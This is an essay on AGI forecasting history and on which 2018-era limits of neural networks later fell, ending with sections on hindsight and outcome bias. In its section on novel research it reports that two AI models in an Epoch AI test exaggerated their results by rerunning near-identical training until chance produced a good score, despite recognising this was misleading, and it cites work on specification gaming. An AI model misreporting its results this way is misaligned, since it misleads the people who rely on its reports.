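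But some of the famous examples are misleading. In 1960 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as rough manual work and face-to-face service. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contains so many other errors that his denial is believable.

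Not everyone in the field shared the optimism. In the earliest known survey, 67 British and American computer scientists said in 1972 when they expected machines with adult human intelligence. Only 27% said 20 years or less, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50.

Muehlhauser found that hype peaked from 1956 to about 1973, and that few experts afterwards discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to narrow jobs such as configuring computer orders. AI researchers popularised the term "AI winter" at a 1984 panel to warn against overselling these programs. The collection of forecasts Muehlhauser examined contains just three dates for human-level AI published from 1971 to 1992.

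The history of AGI forecasting contains roughly one episode of excessive optimism, mainly among a few prominent researchers, rather than a repeated cycle. One episode is a weak basis for correcting later forecasts. In 1962, Good predicted a wait of 16 years. By 2018, 56 years had passed, so his estimate was too short by a factor of at least 3.5. Applying that factor to the 42-year wait in a 2018 forecast of 2060 moves the date to about 2165. But Coulom expected to wait ten years for a Go program that arrived in about two, and correcting the same forecast by his error gives 2026.

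The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the hand-written programs of the time would not lead to general intelligence, and Muehlhauser judged him largely right, for roughly the right reasons. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) presents Marcus's list as a later round of the same dispute. If Marcus was equally right about the networks of 2018, those networks would not become AGI, but their successors might take less time to arrive than the successors to the programs Dreyfus had criticised.

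Muehlhauser was only 70% confident that human-level AI would arrive 10 to 120 years after 2016. If he split the remaining 30% evenly between earlier and later dates, he gave it a 15% chance of arriving within ten years, which is hard to reconcile with his confident prediction that it would take longer.

### The case for taking early dates seriously

Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, drew a different practical conclusion from this research. In May 2016 he wrote that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, which he thought was high enough to justify spending a lot of money on reducing its risks.

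Karnofsky and Baumann disagreed less than they seemed to. The imaginary forecaster of 2018 who expected four breakthroughs in a row gave AGI a 1.2% chance within ten years and a 10% chance within twenty. Apart from the difference in definitions, these figures match both men's. The probability was small for the next decade but not for the one after, so someone preparing for AGI had to plan for both decades.

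Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded an institute for research on AI risk, criticized the reasoning behind late dates in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He thought researchers were estimating how long AGI would take to build with the tools they already had, even though those tools kept improving. He argued that their daily work would always feel hard, because nobody pays experts to do what has become easy. He asked on Twitter how many years ago everything the field could do with neural networks was something one graduate student could now reproduce in a week. The most common answer was five.

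A serious objection to these arguments is that better tools can bring rapid progress on problems that look hard. The record supports this in some areas, such as learning Atari games, but progress was much slower in robotics and in defending image classifiers against attack, even with better tools. The objection shows that current difficulty is a poor guide to dates, but not that AGI is near.

Yudkowsky also argued that nobody can know AGI is decades away without knowing which pieces are missing and how hard they are to find. Even inventors had been badly wrong about what they themselves would soon achieve. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one.

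These examples are striking partly because Yudkowsky chose cases where the invention came soon. As he acknowledged, people had also said "fifty years" when the invention really was fifty years away. One reader of the essay compared the situation to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The player should always expect 20 more rolls, even just before the last one. If success depends on one unpredictable discovery, a forecaster can be surprised when it comes without having forecast badly, but should also give early dates a real chance.

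At a conference where a panel of leading researchers had agreed that AGI was far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one tentatively suggested a robot that puts away clean dishes without breaking them, and another, also tentatively, suggested a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas. Yudkowsky took their hesitation as a sign that the panel had no real model of future progress.

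The two predictions were right. When the essay appeared in October 2017, about a year remained before the deadline, and at the start of 2019 the best published score on the standard schemas was still between 60% and 70%. So the panellists evidently knew something about the next two years. But a system reached 90% later in 2019, which suggests that they could not see much further ahead, and a confident claim about 2050 would have required far more foresight.

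Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, had given a much earlier date. In a 2011–2012 interview series that Muehlhauser later analysed, he gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He reasoned that computing power and data would keep growing exponentially, which would reward researchers for finding learning methods that could use both. In 2023 he still gave a 50% chance by 2028.

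Legg also had to assume that researchers would find the right methods soon after the hardware and data became available. Muehlhauser had noticed that people who extrapolated from hardware usually added some years for the difficulty of software, and that the number of years they added also seemed to be a guess. A forecaster in 2018 had no strong reason to prefer Legg's guess to the sceptics' guesses. However, Legg based his date on measurable trends, so he could check each year whether they continued.

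### Forecasters who changed their minds

Irpan, the critic of deep reinforcement learning, left one of the clearest records. Irpan (2020), in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, set the bar for AGI at 95% of economically valuable work and compared his forecasts from two years:

| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 forecast | 2045 | 2050 | 2070 |
| 2020 forecast | 2035 | 2045 | 2070 |

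He admitted that the specific years came from gut feeling. He also thought the shape of his earlier forecast was absurd, because putting only five years between the 10% and 50% dates implied that AGI was very unlikely for thirty years and then quite likely soon after. His median had barely counted as a long timeline, but his near-term probability was extremely low.

Some of Irpan's reasons show how he had derived a date from a limit. In 2015 most successful deep learning needed labelled examples. Networks were growing by factors of ten, but people can't label data ten times faster every few years, so he expected labelling to slow progress. He calculated from Baidu's scaling results that an image network ten times larger would need about 56 times as much data, which made the problem look worse. Labelling became much less of an obstacle once models such as GPT-3 learned from unlabelled text.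 Irpan wrote that learning without labels had improved far faster than he expected, while transferring skills between tasks had improved more slowly.

After reading Yudkowsky's essay, he decided that he had failed to allow for better tools, and took a few years off his forecast. He also raised the share of progress he expected to come from compute from 50% to 65%, because he now suspected that many human-like abilities would emerge in larger models. He had no idea in 2015 how anyone would build AGI, but in 2020 he could describe a way it might happen, mostly by scaling up existing models. He thought too many things had to go right for this to be likely soon. In January 2024 he moved his 10% date to 2028 but kept his median at 2045.

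Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI and later founded the AI Futures Project, changed his mind much more. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reconstructs his and his colleague Eli Lifland's median forecasts.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | unknown |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | unknown |
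| November 2020 | 2030 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |

Kokotajlo's two earliest medians are rough. In 2018 he gave human-level machine intelligence a 30% chance by 2040. The project inferred a median of 2070 from that, though a constant yearly chance would give about 2061. His November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return", which is not quite the same as AGI. Even so, his median fell by about twenty years during 2020, the year of GPT-3, and hardly any of the limits that sceptics had listed in 2018 had been fully solved by then.

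His 2018 forecast also shows why people shouldn't be judged by their medians alone. His median implied a very long timeline, yet he gave human-level AI nearly a one-in-three chance by 2040. Researchers in the 2019 survey had a median ten years earlier, but they gave the milestone in their survey only an 18% chance by 2040.

Lifland changed his estimate later and more gradually. In 2021 he deliberately kept his date late because he thought people interested in AI safety were biased towards early ones, a worry Baumann had also raised. A year later he found he had badly underestimated progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and moved his median date earlier by ten years.

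Matthew Barnett had offered to bet against people who expected AGI soon. In *Updating my AI timelines*, written in late 2022, he explained that he had expected language models to struggle with long chains of reasoning, where a single mistake can ruin the result, and had treated this as a strong barrier. Using ChatGPT convinced him that this problem was no harder than others on which models were already making progress. He had also built a forecast that pointed to human-level language models by 2030, but had trusted his intuition over it. His new median for AI that causes explosive economic growth was about 2047, partly because he now expected regulation to delay it by three to ten years rather than twenty.

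Forecasts have also moved later at times. During 2025, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to the end of 2030, as progress fell behind the scenario his group had published. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that his median date for AI that can take over a company's software engineering then moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's forecast moved earlier by a similar amount.

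## Which limits larger models removed and which remain

Most of the limits that sceptics had listed in 2018 still stood when Kokotajlo shortened his timeline in 2020. By December 2026 many had fallen, but for different reasons. Each limit belongs to one of four groups, according to what happened when researchers repeated the original test or a close equivalent:

- More data and compute removed it. A model trained in the same general way as its predecessors, only larger and on more data, came close to people on the test.
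- A further method removed it. Larger models still failed until developers added something else, such as reinforcement learning on checked answers.
- Developers bypassed it. The weakness reappears under the original conditions, but systems now do the work in a way that avoids those conditions.
- It is still present. The best systems fail the test often enough to restrict what people can use them for.

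| Limit | Group | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun questions that need common sense | More data and compute | GPT-3 scored 88.3% without practice questions |
| A labelled dataset for each language task | More data and compute | GPT-3 learned many tasks from examples in its prompt |
| Reliance on texture in photographs | More data and compute | ViT-22B matched the shape in 87% of answers |
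| Learning an Atari game in two hours | Further method | EfficientZero's world model |
| Combining known words in new commands | Further method | A prompt that split up the commands raised accuracy from 16% to 99% |
| Competition mathematics | Further method | Reinforcement learning on checked answers |
| Learning to act with no prior knowledge | Bypassed | Developers start from a pretrained model |
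| Rare situations on the road | Bypassed | Remote workers answer the cars' questions |
| Images altered to mislead | Still present | 73.7% accuracy under attack on small photographs |
| Blind spots in Go programs | Still present | New attackers beat every defence tested |
| Housework in unfamiliar homes | Still present | Figure's robots failed 44% of trials |

Some of these placements are debatable. For example, retraining on stylised pictures also reduced the reliance on texture, so more data was not the only way to remove it. Six other limits need more explanation.

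### Abstraction from a few examples

François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that researchers were measuring the wrong thing. Developers could make a program good at almost any known task by giving it enough data and compute, which he called "buying skill", according to *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (2025). He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a learner turns experience and built-in knowledge into skill at tasks it has not met before. In a much simplified form, a system's score on a task is

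difficulty of generalising ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience),

averaged over many tasks. AlphaGo Zero would do badly on this measure because it played millions of games to learn one.

Chollet made 1,000 puzzles by hand, called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to test for this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which the second grid is a transformed version of the first. In one puzzle, the first grid contains green outlines, and in the second every closed outline is filled with yellow. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) notes that they avoid language so that people and machines can compete fairly.

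The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written grid operations. GPT-3 scored 0% when asked directly, and GPT-4o scored 5% four years later, so scaling up pretraining had barely helped. ARC Prize (2024), which now runs the contests, reported that the best contest score rose from 33% to 55.5% in 2024. Many of the leading entries continued training on each puzzle's own examples before answering. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 75.7%. ARC Prize first estimated the cost at about $20 a puzzle, and later at about $200.

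ARC Prize has since released two harder versions. ARC-AGI-2 uses more complicated grids. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules and goal the player must discover without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people.

| Test | Date | System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | Contest winner | 24% | $0.20 a puzzle |
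| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Contest winner | 91.25% | not given |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Leading models | under 1% | not given |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra with only its own notes | 62.7% | $26,098 in all |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra keeping its earlier reasoning | 99.9% | $18,817 in all |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 with only its own notes | 81.2% | not given |

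The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The two rows for GPT-6 Astra differ mainly in the software around the model. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had also traced an earlier model's low score to the official software, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out each game again at every move. Keeping that reasoning, and summarising old material instead of deleting it, raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth of the output, according to *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). Some of the model's apparent lack of intelligence was therefore a lack of memory. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its own agent software raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

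GPT-6 Astra also learned the games quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people even after they could solve the games. People are still much cheaper: they earned about $12.78 per game attempted and $5 more for finishing it, so $18,817 would pay for more than 1,000 completed games.

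Abstraction is one of the limits that a further method removed. ARC Prize (2025) credited the progress to models that reason before answering and to programs that repeatedly revise their own solutions. It considered the reasoning models as important an invention as language models themselves. Very small systems have made progress too. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes a network trained from random weights in an hour and a half on one graphics chip, using only the puzzles. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles for $0.000035 a puzzle. Combined with the previous year's winning network, the program scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which gives some support to Marcus's view that neural networks and symbolic programs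 work better together.

### The appetite for text

Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, so a 13-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million. BERT was trained on 3.3 billion. In 2019 Marten van Schijndel, Aaron Mueller and Tal Linzen trained recurrent networks of different sizes on different amounts of text and tested whether the networks gave grammatical sentences higher probability than ungrammatical ones. In "Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models", they reported that the gains shrank as the networks and the training text grew, and estimated that matching human performance would take an unrealistic amount of text. GPT and BERT did worse than these networks on some constructions.

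Developers then trained models on amounts of text that would have seemed unrealistic in 2019. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At three-quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times what a 13-year-old has heard. Later models write grammatical prose in dozens of languages, so the supposed barrier to good grammar is gone. But the gap between how much language machines and children learn from is thousands of times wider than it was for BERT.

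The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, tests how much of this text a model needs. In its main category, entrants may use at most 100 million words, including transcribed speech and children's books. The winner of the first contest, a modified BERT from the University of Oslo, scored slightly higher overall than Llama 2, which Meta had trained on two trillion tokens. The two models did about equally well on grammar, but Llama 2 did better on the broader tests of language understanding. The Oslo model had also gone through its text hundreds of times, which no child does. Many entrants tried ordering the text from easy to hard, with little success. In the second contest, the organisers found that entries trained with more compute generally scored higher.

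BabyLM suggests that grammar does not require trillions of words, and that most of the extra text goes towards knowledge of the world. No entry came close to a teenager's general competence. Developers got around models' inefficient learning because the web contained enough text to make up for it. The inefficiency still matters where text is scarce, as it is for small languages and for skills people rarely describe in writing.

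### Confident error

A system that makes mistakes is easier to use if its confidence indicates how likely it is to be right. A classifier that is 80% confident about each of 100 images, for example, should get about 80 right. In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues tested image and text classifiers and found that recent deep networks were typically overconfident, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 4 to 10 percentage points, whereas a small network from the 1990s had been well calibrated. Dividing all of a network's scores by one suitably chosen number before turning them into probabilities removed most of the gap.

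GPT-2's probabilities were informative too. It answered few factual questions correctly, but it got 63% right among the 1% it was most confident about. A forecaster in 2019 could reasonably have expected this problem to go away soon.

It didn't, because a language model can contain information about its own uncertainty and still give a confident answer. In September 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, blamed the way developers score models. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing never lowers the score. A fairer test would subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects

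*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points. A model that is 60% sure should stay silent, because answering would lose it 0.6 points on average, while one that is 90% sure should answer.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured the problem in autumn 2026 with difficult factual questions. It looked at the questions each model failed to answer correctly and counted how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

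| Model | Share of those questions on which it guessed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

These figures are shares of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, not of the whole test. A model that answered 60% of all questions correctly and guessed wrong on 59% of the rest would give wrong answers to about 24% of the test. A model can also get a low rate by refusing questions it could have answered. Still, the difference between 59% and 4% is too large for confident error to be an unavoidable property of language models. Some of the most capable systems still make confident errors, but Google's results suggest that training can greatly reduce them.

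### Learning after deployment

In 2015–2019, neural networks could not easily improve over months the way an employee does at a job, because of catastrophic forgetting. A network stores everything it knows in the same weights, so training it on a second task overwrites what it learned from the first.

James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a partial remedy in 2017. After the first task, their program estimates how much performance depends on each weight *w*ᵢ and records this as a number *F*ᵢ. During the second task, training minimises

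error on the new task + (*λ*/2) × Σ *F*ᵢ (*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ*)²,

where *w*ᵢ* is the weight's old value and *λ* controls how strongly the program protects old knowledge. Weights that matter little to the first task can change freely, and important ones stay near their old values. One network learned ten Atari games this way, but it did not do as well as ten separate networks.

Developers have mostly avoided the problem since then. They train a model on everything at once, leave its weights unchanged after release and replace it with a better one some months later. In the meantime the model can learn from its input, including notes it has written, as GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC games.

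Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested whether such notes can replace experience. Models played the opening part of *Earthborne Rangers*, a complicated and fairly obscure card-based game, 10 or 30 times in a row. They had the rules, were encouraged to take notes, and knew that only the last fifth of the games would count. None clearly improved. An expert completed 20 of 21 objectives, and every model completed far fewer. The player loses cards each round, and the day ends when none are left. Random play lost 3.5 cards a round, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1, and the expert lost about 0.6.

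The models also failed to experiment. They could build many kinds of deck, some perhaps twice as strong as others, but mostly kept to a few. A strategy guide written by an experienced player helped them achieve only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, though Epoch AI later found that a more detailed guide helped more.

The human side of the comparison is weak because it relies on one player's recollections. The result may also be out of date. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra nearly completed that test a few months later. But an ARC game is much shorter than a month in a job, and solving it quickly doesn't show that a model can keep improving.

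Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in six months, the best models went from struggling at the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. The gain came from replacing old models with new ones. The inability to learn on the job is therefore still a limit, although frequent new releases make it less of a handicap than it would have seemed in 2018.

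### Causes and correlations

Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for his work on probability and causation, gave the best-known version of this objection. In 2018 he described the achievements of deep learning as "just curve fitting". He distinguished three kinds of question: what tends to go together, what would happen if someone intervened, and what would have happened if things had been different. He argued that no one can answer the other two from data about the first alone.

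Suppose doctors treat 1,000 patients and give a drug mainly to those who are severely ill.

| | Given the drug | Recovered | Not given the drug | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 100 | 95% | 400 | 90% |
| Severe cases | 400 | 50% | 100 | 40% |
| All patients | 500 | 59% | 500 | 80% |

A network that sees only the bottom row will learn that patients who take the drug are less likely to recover. That is a correct prediction, but it is bad advice, because the drug helps in both groups. To find its effect, someone has to know that severity influences both treatment and recovery, and then calculate

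P(recovery if everyone takes the drug) = Σ P(recovery given the drug and severity *z*) × P(*z*).

With equal numbers of mild and severe cases, this gives 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% = 72.5%. Without the drug it would be 65%.

Pearl's argument is mathematically correct, but it applies to a system that has only observations and no information about how they arose. A language model's training text contains many descriptions of experiments and explanations of why things happened. In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported that GPT-4 correctly identified which of two named quantities causes the other, such as altitude and temperature, in 97% of cases. It was probably recalling facts rather than working them out. The same year, Zhijing Jin and colleagues wrote questions that required formal causal calculation, many of them about invented situations. GPT-4 got about 62% right, or 70% with a prompt that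 led it through the steps.

Agents can also run experiments. In his newsletter *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes a 2026 test in which an agent must measure how an unknown material conducts heat. The agent gets a simulator and data from one experiment, and can design four more. The simulator may leave out real physics, such as heat escaping through the sides, and the agent isn't told when it does. When physics was missing, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. To succeed, an agent has to notice that its model of the causes is wrong and choose an experiment that shows why, which is close to what Pearl said curve fitting could not do.

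Correlations alone still don't identify causes, but developers have bypassed this limit because the best models now have background knowledge and can intervene. The games in ARC-AGI-3 also required models to work out causes by acting, and ARC Prize concluded that GPT-6 Astra had met that requirement. ARC Prize cautioned, however, that the games have fixed rules and are far simpler than the real world.

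### Novel research

Researchers surveyed in 2016 thought it would be decades before machines could do a researcher's job, and few people on either side of the debate thought machines might soon do original research. By late 2026 machines had surpassed almost everyone's expectations in mathematics, but they were still mediocre at devising new machine learning methods.

OpenAI noted in its post on the ARC games that its GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks of points and lines that had been open since the 1970s. Faisal also lists two famous results, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem with an outside force and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. Live Science reported that about 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes solution in 88 hours, which is about 880,000 agent-hours, or 100 years of continuous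 work by one agent.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU hours each to invent a way of improving a model after pretraining. Epoch AI compared their techniques with SDPO, a recent method in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or could use the internet. Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying older methods, but it slowed training so much that the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared runs of similar length. Fable's technique did not help.

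Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, even though their own reasoning identified this as misleading. Newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper still fell short of its result, so having the right idea was not the only difficulty.

Other tests gave mixed results. In August 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect had agents compete to speed up a model's training. It found large differences between the agents, but no fundamentally new method. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable introduced new ideas in a similar contest for image classifiers, where earlier models had mostly adjusted settings. In a study of two unpublished research questions, agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had set the questions rejected both of the agents' papers.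 *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* attributes such failures to a lack of creativity and judgment.

Epoch AI's 3,000 hours were a tiny amount compared with the Navier–Stokes effort, so the two attempts were not equal. The bigger difference may be in how researchers recognise success. A computer can check every line of a proof, which lets thousands of agents discard bad ideas quickly. A new training method takes hours of computing to test, and the results are noisy enough that a useless method can look good. A further method therefore removed the limit on formal mathematics, but the limit on open-ended research remains.

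### What the fallen limits had in common

One explanation is that the limits larger models removed came from training networks from scratch on narrow data, while those that remain concern worst-case reliability and the speed of learning. This fits much of the evidence. Pretraining supplied the broad knowledge that earlier reading programs and reinforcement learning agents had lacked. Errors on altered images and the blind spots of Go programs are worst-case failures.

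But several cases do not fit. Atari agents and Vakde's network for ARC puzzles became efficient without pretraining. GPT-6 Astra learned new games in fewer actions than people, so slow learning is no longer a general weakness. Learning that lasts, either in the weights or over a long series of attempts, is still slow. Guessing on 59% of failed questions is a common failure, and household robots also fail in ordinary conditions.

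The source of the training signal explains the pattern better. Developers overcame these limits when they could get huge amounts of relevant data cheaply, as they could for language and photographs, or when a program could score attempts automatically, as in games, mathematics and ARC puzzles. Household robots have neither advantage, and research judgment has little of either. Confident errors also fit this explanation, since the usual automatic scores reward guessing. Attacks are harder to prevent because an opponent can keep searching for cases that the training data missed.

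*Earthborne Rangers* fits this explanation poorly, because the game has a clear score but the models did not learn from it. This is probably because a score helps developers who use it in training much more than it helps a finished model that can only take notes. Epoch AI suspects that focused training would improve results on the game and that no company has tried it.

A forecaster in 2018 could have found part of this pattern by asking whether a failure shrank as the training data became more varied, and how hard that variety would be to produce. More varied training had helped CoinRun agents, the networks that failed on "jump" and the classifiers that relied on texture, and in all three cases a program could generate the extra data. Robot grasping also improved with more data, but each attempt took a real arm several seconds. Training on altered images was much less successful.

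These answers would have correctly separated the limits that disappeared quickly from those that disappeared slowly or not at all. They would have been much less useful for common sense, because no comparable measurements existed until the language models of June 2018, and misleading about confident error, which seemed easy to fix. They would not have shown that reinforcement learning on checked answers would succeed in mathematics, because that depended on pretrained models that did not yet exist.

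### Whether the remaining limits are the ones that matter

Critics can accept every improvement and still argue that machines lack what makes intelligence general. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. By that standard, a model trained on 270,000 times as much text as a child reads is a failure even if it writes excellent prose, and a model that cannot improve at a card game after 30 attempts lacks a basic part of intelligence. On this view, developers removed only the limits that money could remove, by buying skill on a larger scale than Chollet imagined in 2019.

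Tests of ordinary work also give this argument some force under the economic definition of AGI. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announced results for six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. A model that completes about two-thirds of an assignment, and may be wrong about which parts are missing, needs close supervision.

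Some reply that machines can change the world or help build better machines without all of these abilities. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, argues that AI already automates a major component of AI research, because most of the people he meets at leading laboratories now write code entirely through AI systems. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that machines that would fail alone can still speed up research if people supply the judgment and machines do the rest. Critics answer that other constraints may then hold progress back. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* suggests two, the supply of compute and the need to collect data from real experiments.

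The other reply is that the remaining limits are receding too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. ARC Prize chose to test efficient learning in unfamiliar games because it expected machines to stay behind people there, but they caught up within about six months. It is now preparing ARC-AGI-4 to test for invention. ARC Prize had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so the new test does not raise its standard after the fact, but it was wrong about which ability would be hard for machines.

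The critics are right that the remaining limits still separate current systems from AGI. Almost all jobs require people to learn from experience and to know when they are unsure, and many require physical skill. But these limits support a late date for AGI only if there is also reason to expect slow progress on them. Progress in robotics and resistance to attack has been slow so far, which is a reason to expect slow progress there. Learning on the job and original research have been measured for only a year or two, which is too short to justify confidence in either fast or slow progress.

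## How to judge an old forecast without hindsight

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to overestimate how predictable it was and to judge the thinking behind a decision by its result. Psychologists have studied both errors. Many of the limits that sceptics listed in 2018 had been overcome by late 2026, but these errors make it unreliable to conclude from this that people who expected AGI late should have known better.

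### Hindsight bias

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes the classic experiments from 1975. Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same account with an extra sentence naming one of the four as the actual outcome, which was false for three of these groups.

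Students without the extra sentence gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. False reports also raised estimates. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome a 38.4% chance, compared with 21.3% in the uninformed group. Fischhoff tested 24 reported outcomes, and each seemed more likely to the students who believed it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The reports roughly doubled an outcome's perceived odds and had a larger effect on unlikely outcomes.

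The extra sentence also changed which facts seemed important. Students who thought the British had won rated the relevance of British officers having "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at an average of 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 among those who thought the Gurkhas had won. Hindsight could easily have a similar effect on how we judge the first GPT paper, which looks much more important now than it did to most people in June 2018.

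Fischhoff then told other students the outcome but asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. This hardly helped, and the reported outcome still gained 9.2 points. In a related study, people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Months later, if they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. A written forecast is therefore much better evidence of what someone expected than their memory is.

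Suppose someone now believes that, on the evidence available in early 2019, language models had a 40% chance of writing working software within a few years. If hindsight has doubled the odds, they would have said 25% at the time. This correction is rough, since it comes from experiments on students reading about obscure events. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated psychology studies, lists three replications of Fischhoff's paper. One, with 890 people, found a moderately large effect, but two smaller ones failed to find one. The idea does not depend on Fischhoff's paper alone, though. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) counts more than 800 papers on the subject, in fields from medicine to politics.

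Their review recommends thinking of other ways the same outcome could have happened, which reduces hindsight bias. It also reports that the bias is stronger when people have a good story about why something happened. The rise of language models has a very good story, in which larger networks and more text steadily produced more ability. It helps to write the opposite history, in which GPT-3 turned out barely better than GPT-2 and companies lost interest. Most of the evidence from 2018, including BERT's reliance on shortcuts and the shallow scaling curves for language, would fit that history about as well as it fits the real one.

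### Outcome bias

Someone who estimates the old probabilities correctly can still judge a forecaster unfairly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician offers a 55-year-old man with heart trouble an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. The students gave the physician's decision to operate an average rating of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although they knew the risk was 8% in both versions.

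Across all seven pairs of cases, a good result raised the rating by 0.70. People in Baron and Hershey's experiments said, when asked, that results should not affect such ratings, so people can agree with the principle and still not follow it. Twenty students is a small sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) describes a replication with 692 people that found the same bias.

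The original experiment also suggests that people judging a forecast can partly correct for hindsight by asking what they would say about the same reasoning if the opposite had happened. Each student saw both versions of every case and gave both the same rating in 46% of the pairs, often because they remembered their earlier answer.

Results are still fair evidence when nobody knows what a decision-maker knew, because a bad result then makes it somewhat more likely that the decision was bad. Results from a series of similar decisions also show how often a person's judgment leads to good outcomes. Most respondents to the AI surveys gave dates without reasons, so readers have little but their track record to judge them by. Cotra published every input to her model, so readers can check her reasoning directly.

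### Accurate, reasonable and well informed

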